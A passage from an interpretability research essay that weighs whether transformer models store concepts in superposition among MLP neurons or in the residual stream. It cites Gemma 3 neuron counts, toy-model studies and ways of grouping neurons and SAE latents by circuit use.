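Most of the disputed clusters, however, come from SAEs trained on the residual stream, where superposition is possible even if individual neurons are interpretable. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to unrelated concepts. Superposition among neurons causes polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can have other causes. Finding neurons that each respond to one concept is therefore evidence against superposition among the neurons, but it doesn't show how their outputs are arranged once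 the model adds them together.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise and the residual stream needs compression far more. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons each, about 1.3 million in total, all writing to a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. If those neurons write more than 5,376 distinct concepts, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. This is the best reply in defense of superposition, because it works even if every neuron is readable. It would fail only if all the model's knowledge were built from combinations of a few thousand features.

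There is also a case for superposition among neurons, at least in small models. Anthropic trained toy models to reproduce signs of interference that Bricken and colleagues had seen in their one-layer model. The one-layer model had only 512 neurons, and features in a larger model may not have to share neurons as much.

Groups are still necessary if neurons replace latents. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons on a token, or 53 for every dimension of its residual stream. Later layers can't read that many neurons separately, so they must read many of the outputs together or not at all. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. Tigges and colleagues sorted the activations of a single neuron by the circuits they take part in, and sorting many neurons this way would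 group them by use. Researchers could also sort SAE latents this way and then check how many of the resulting groups contain latents with similar decoder directions.
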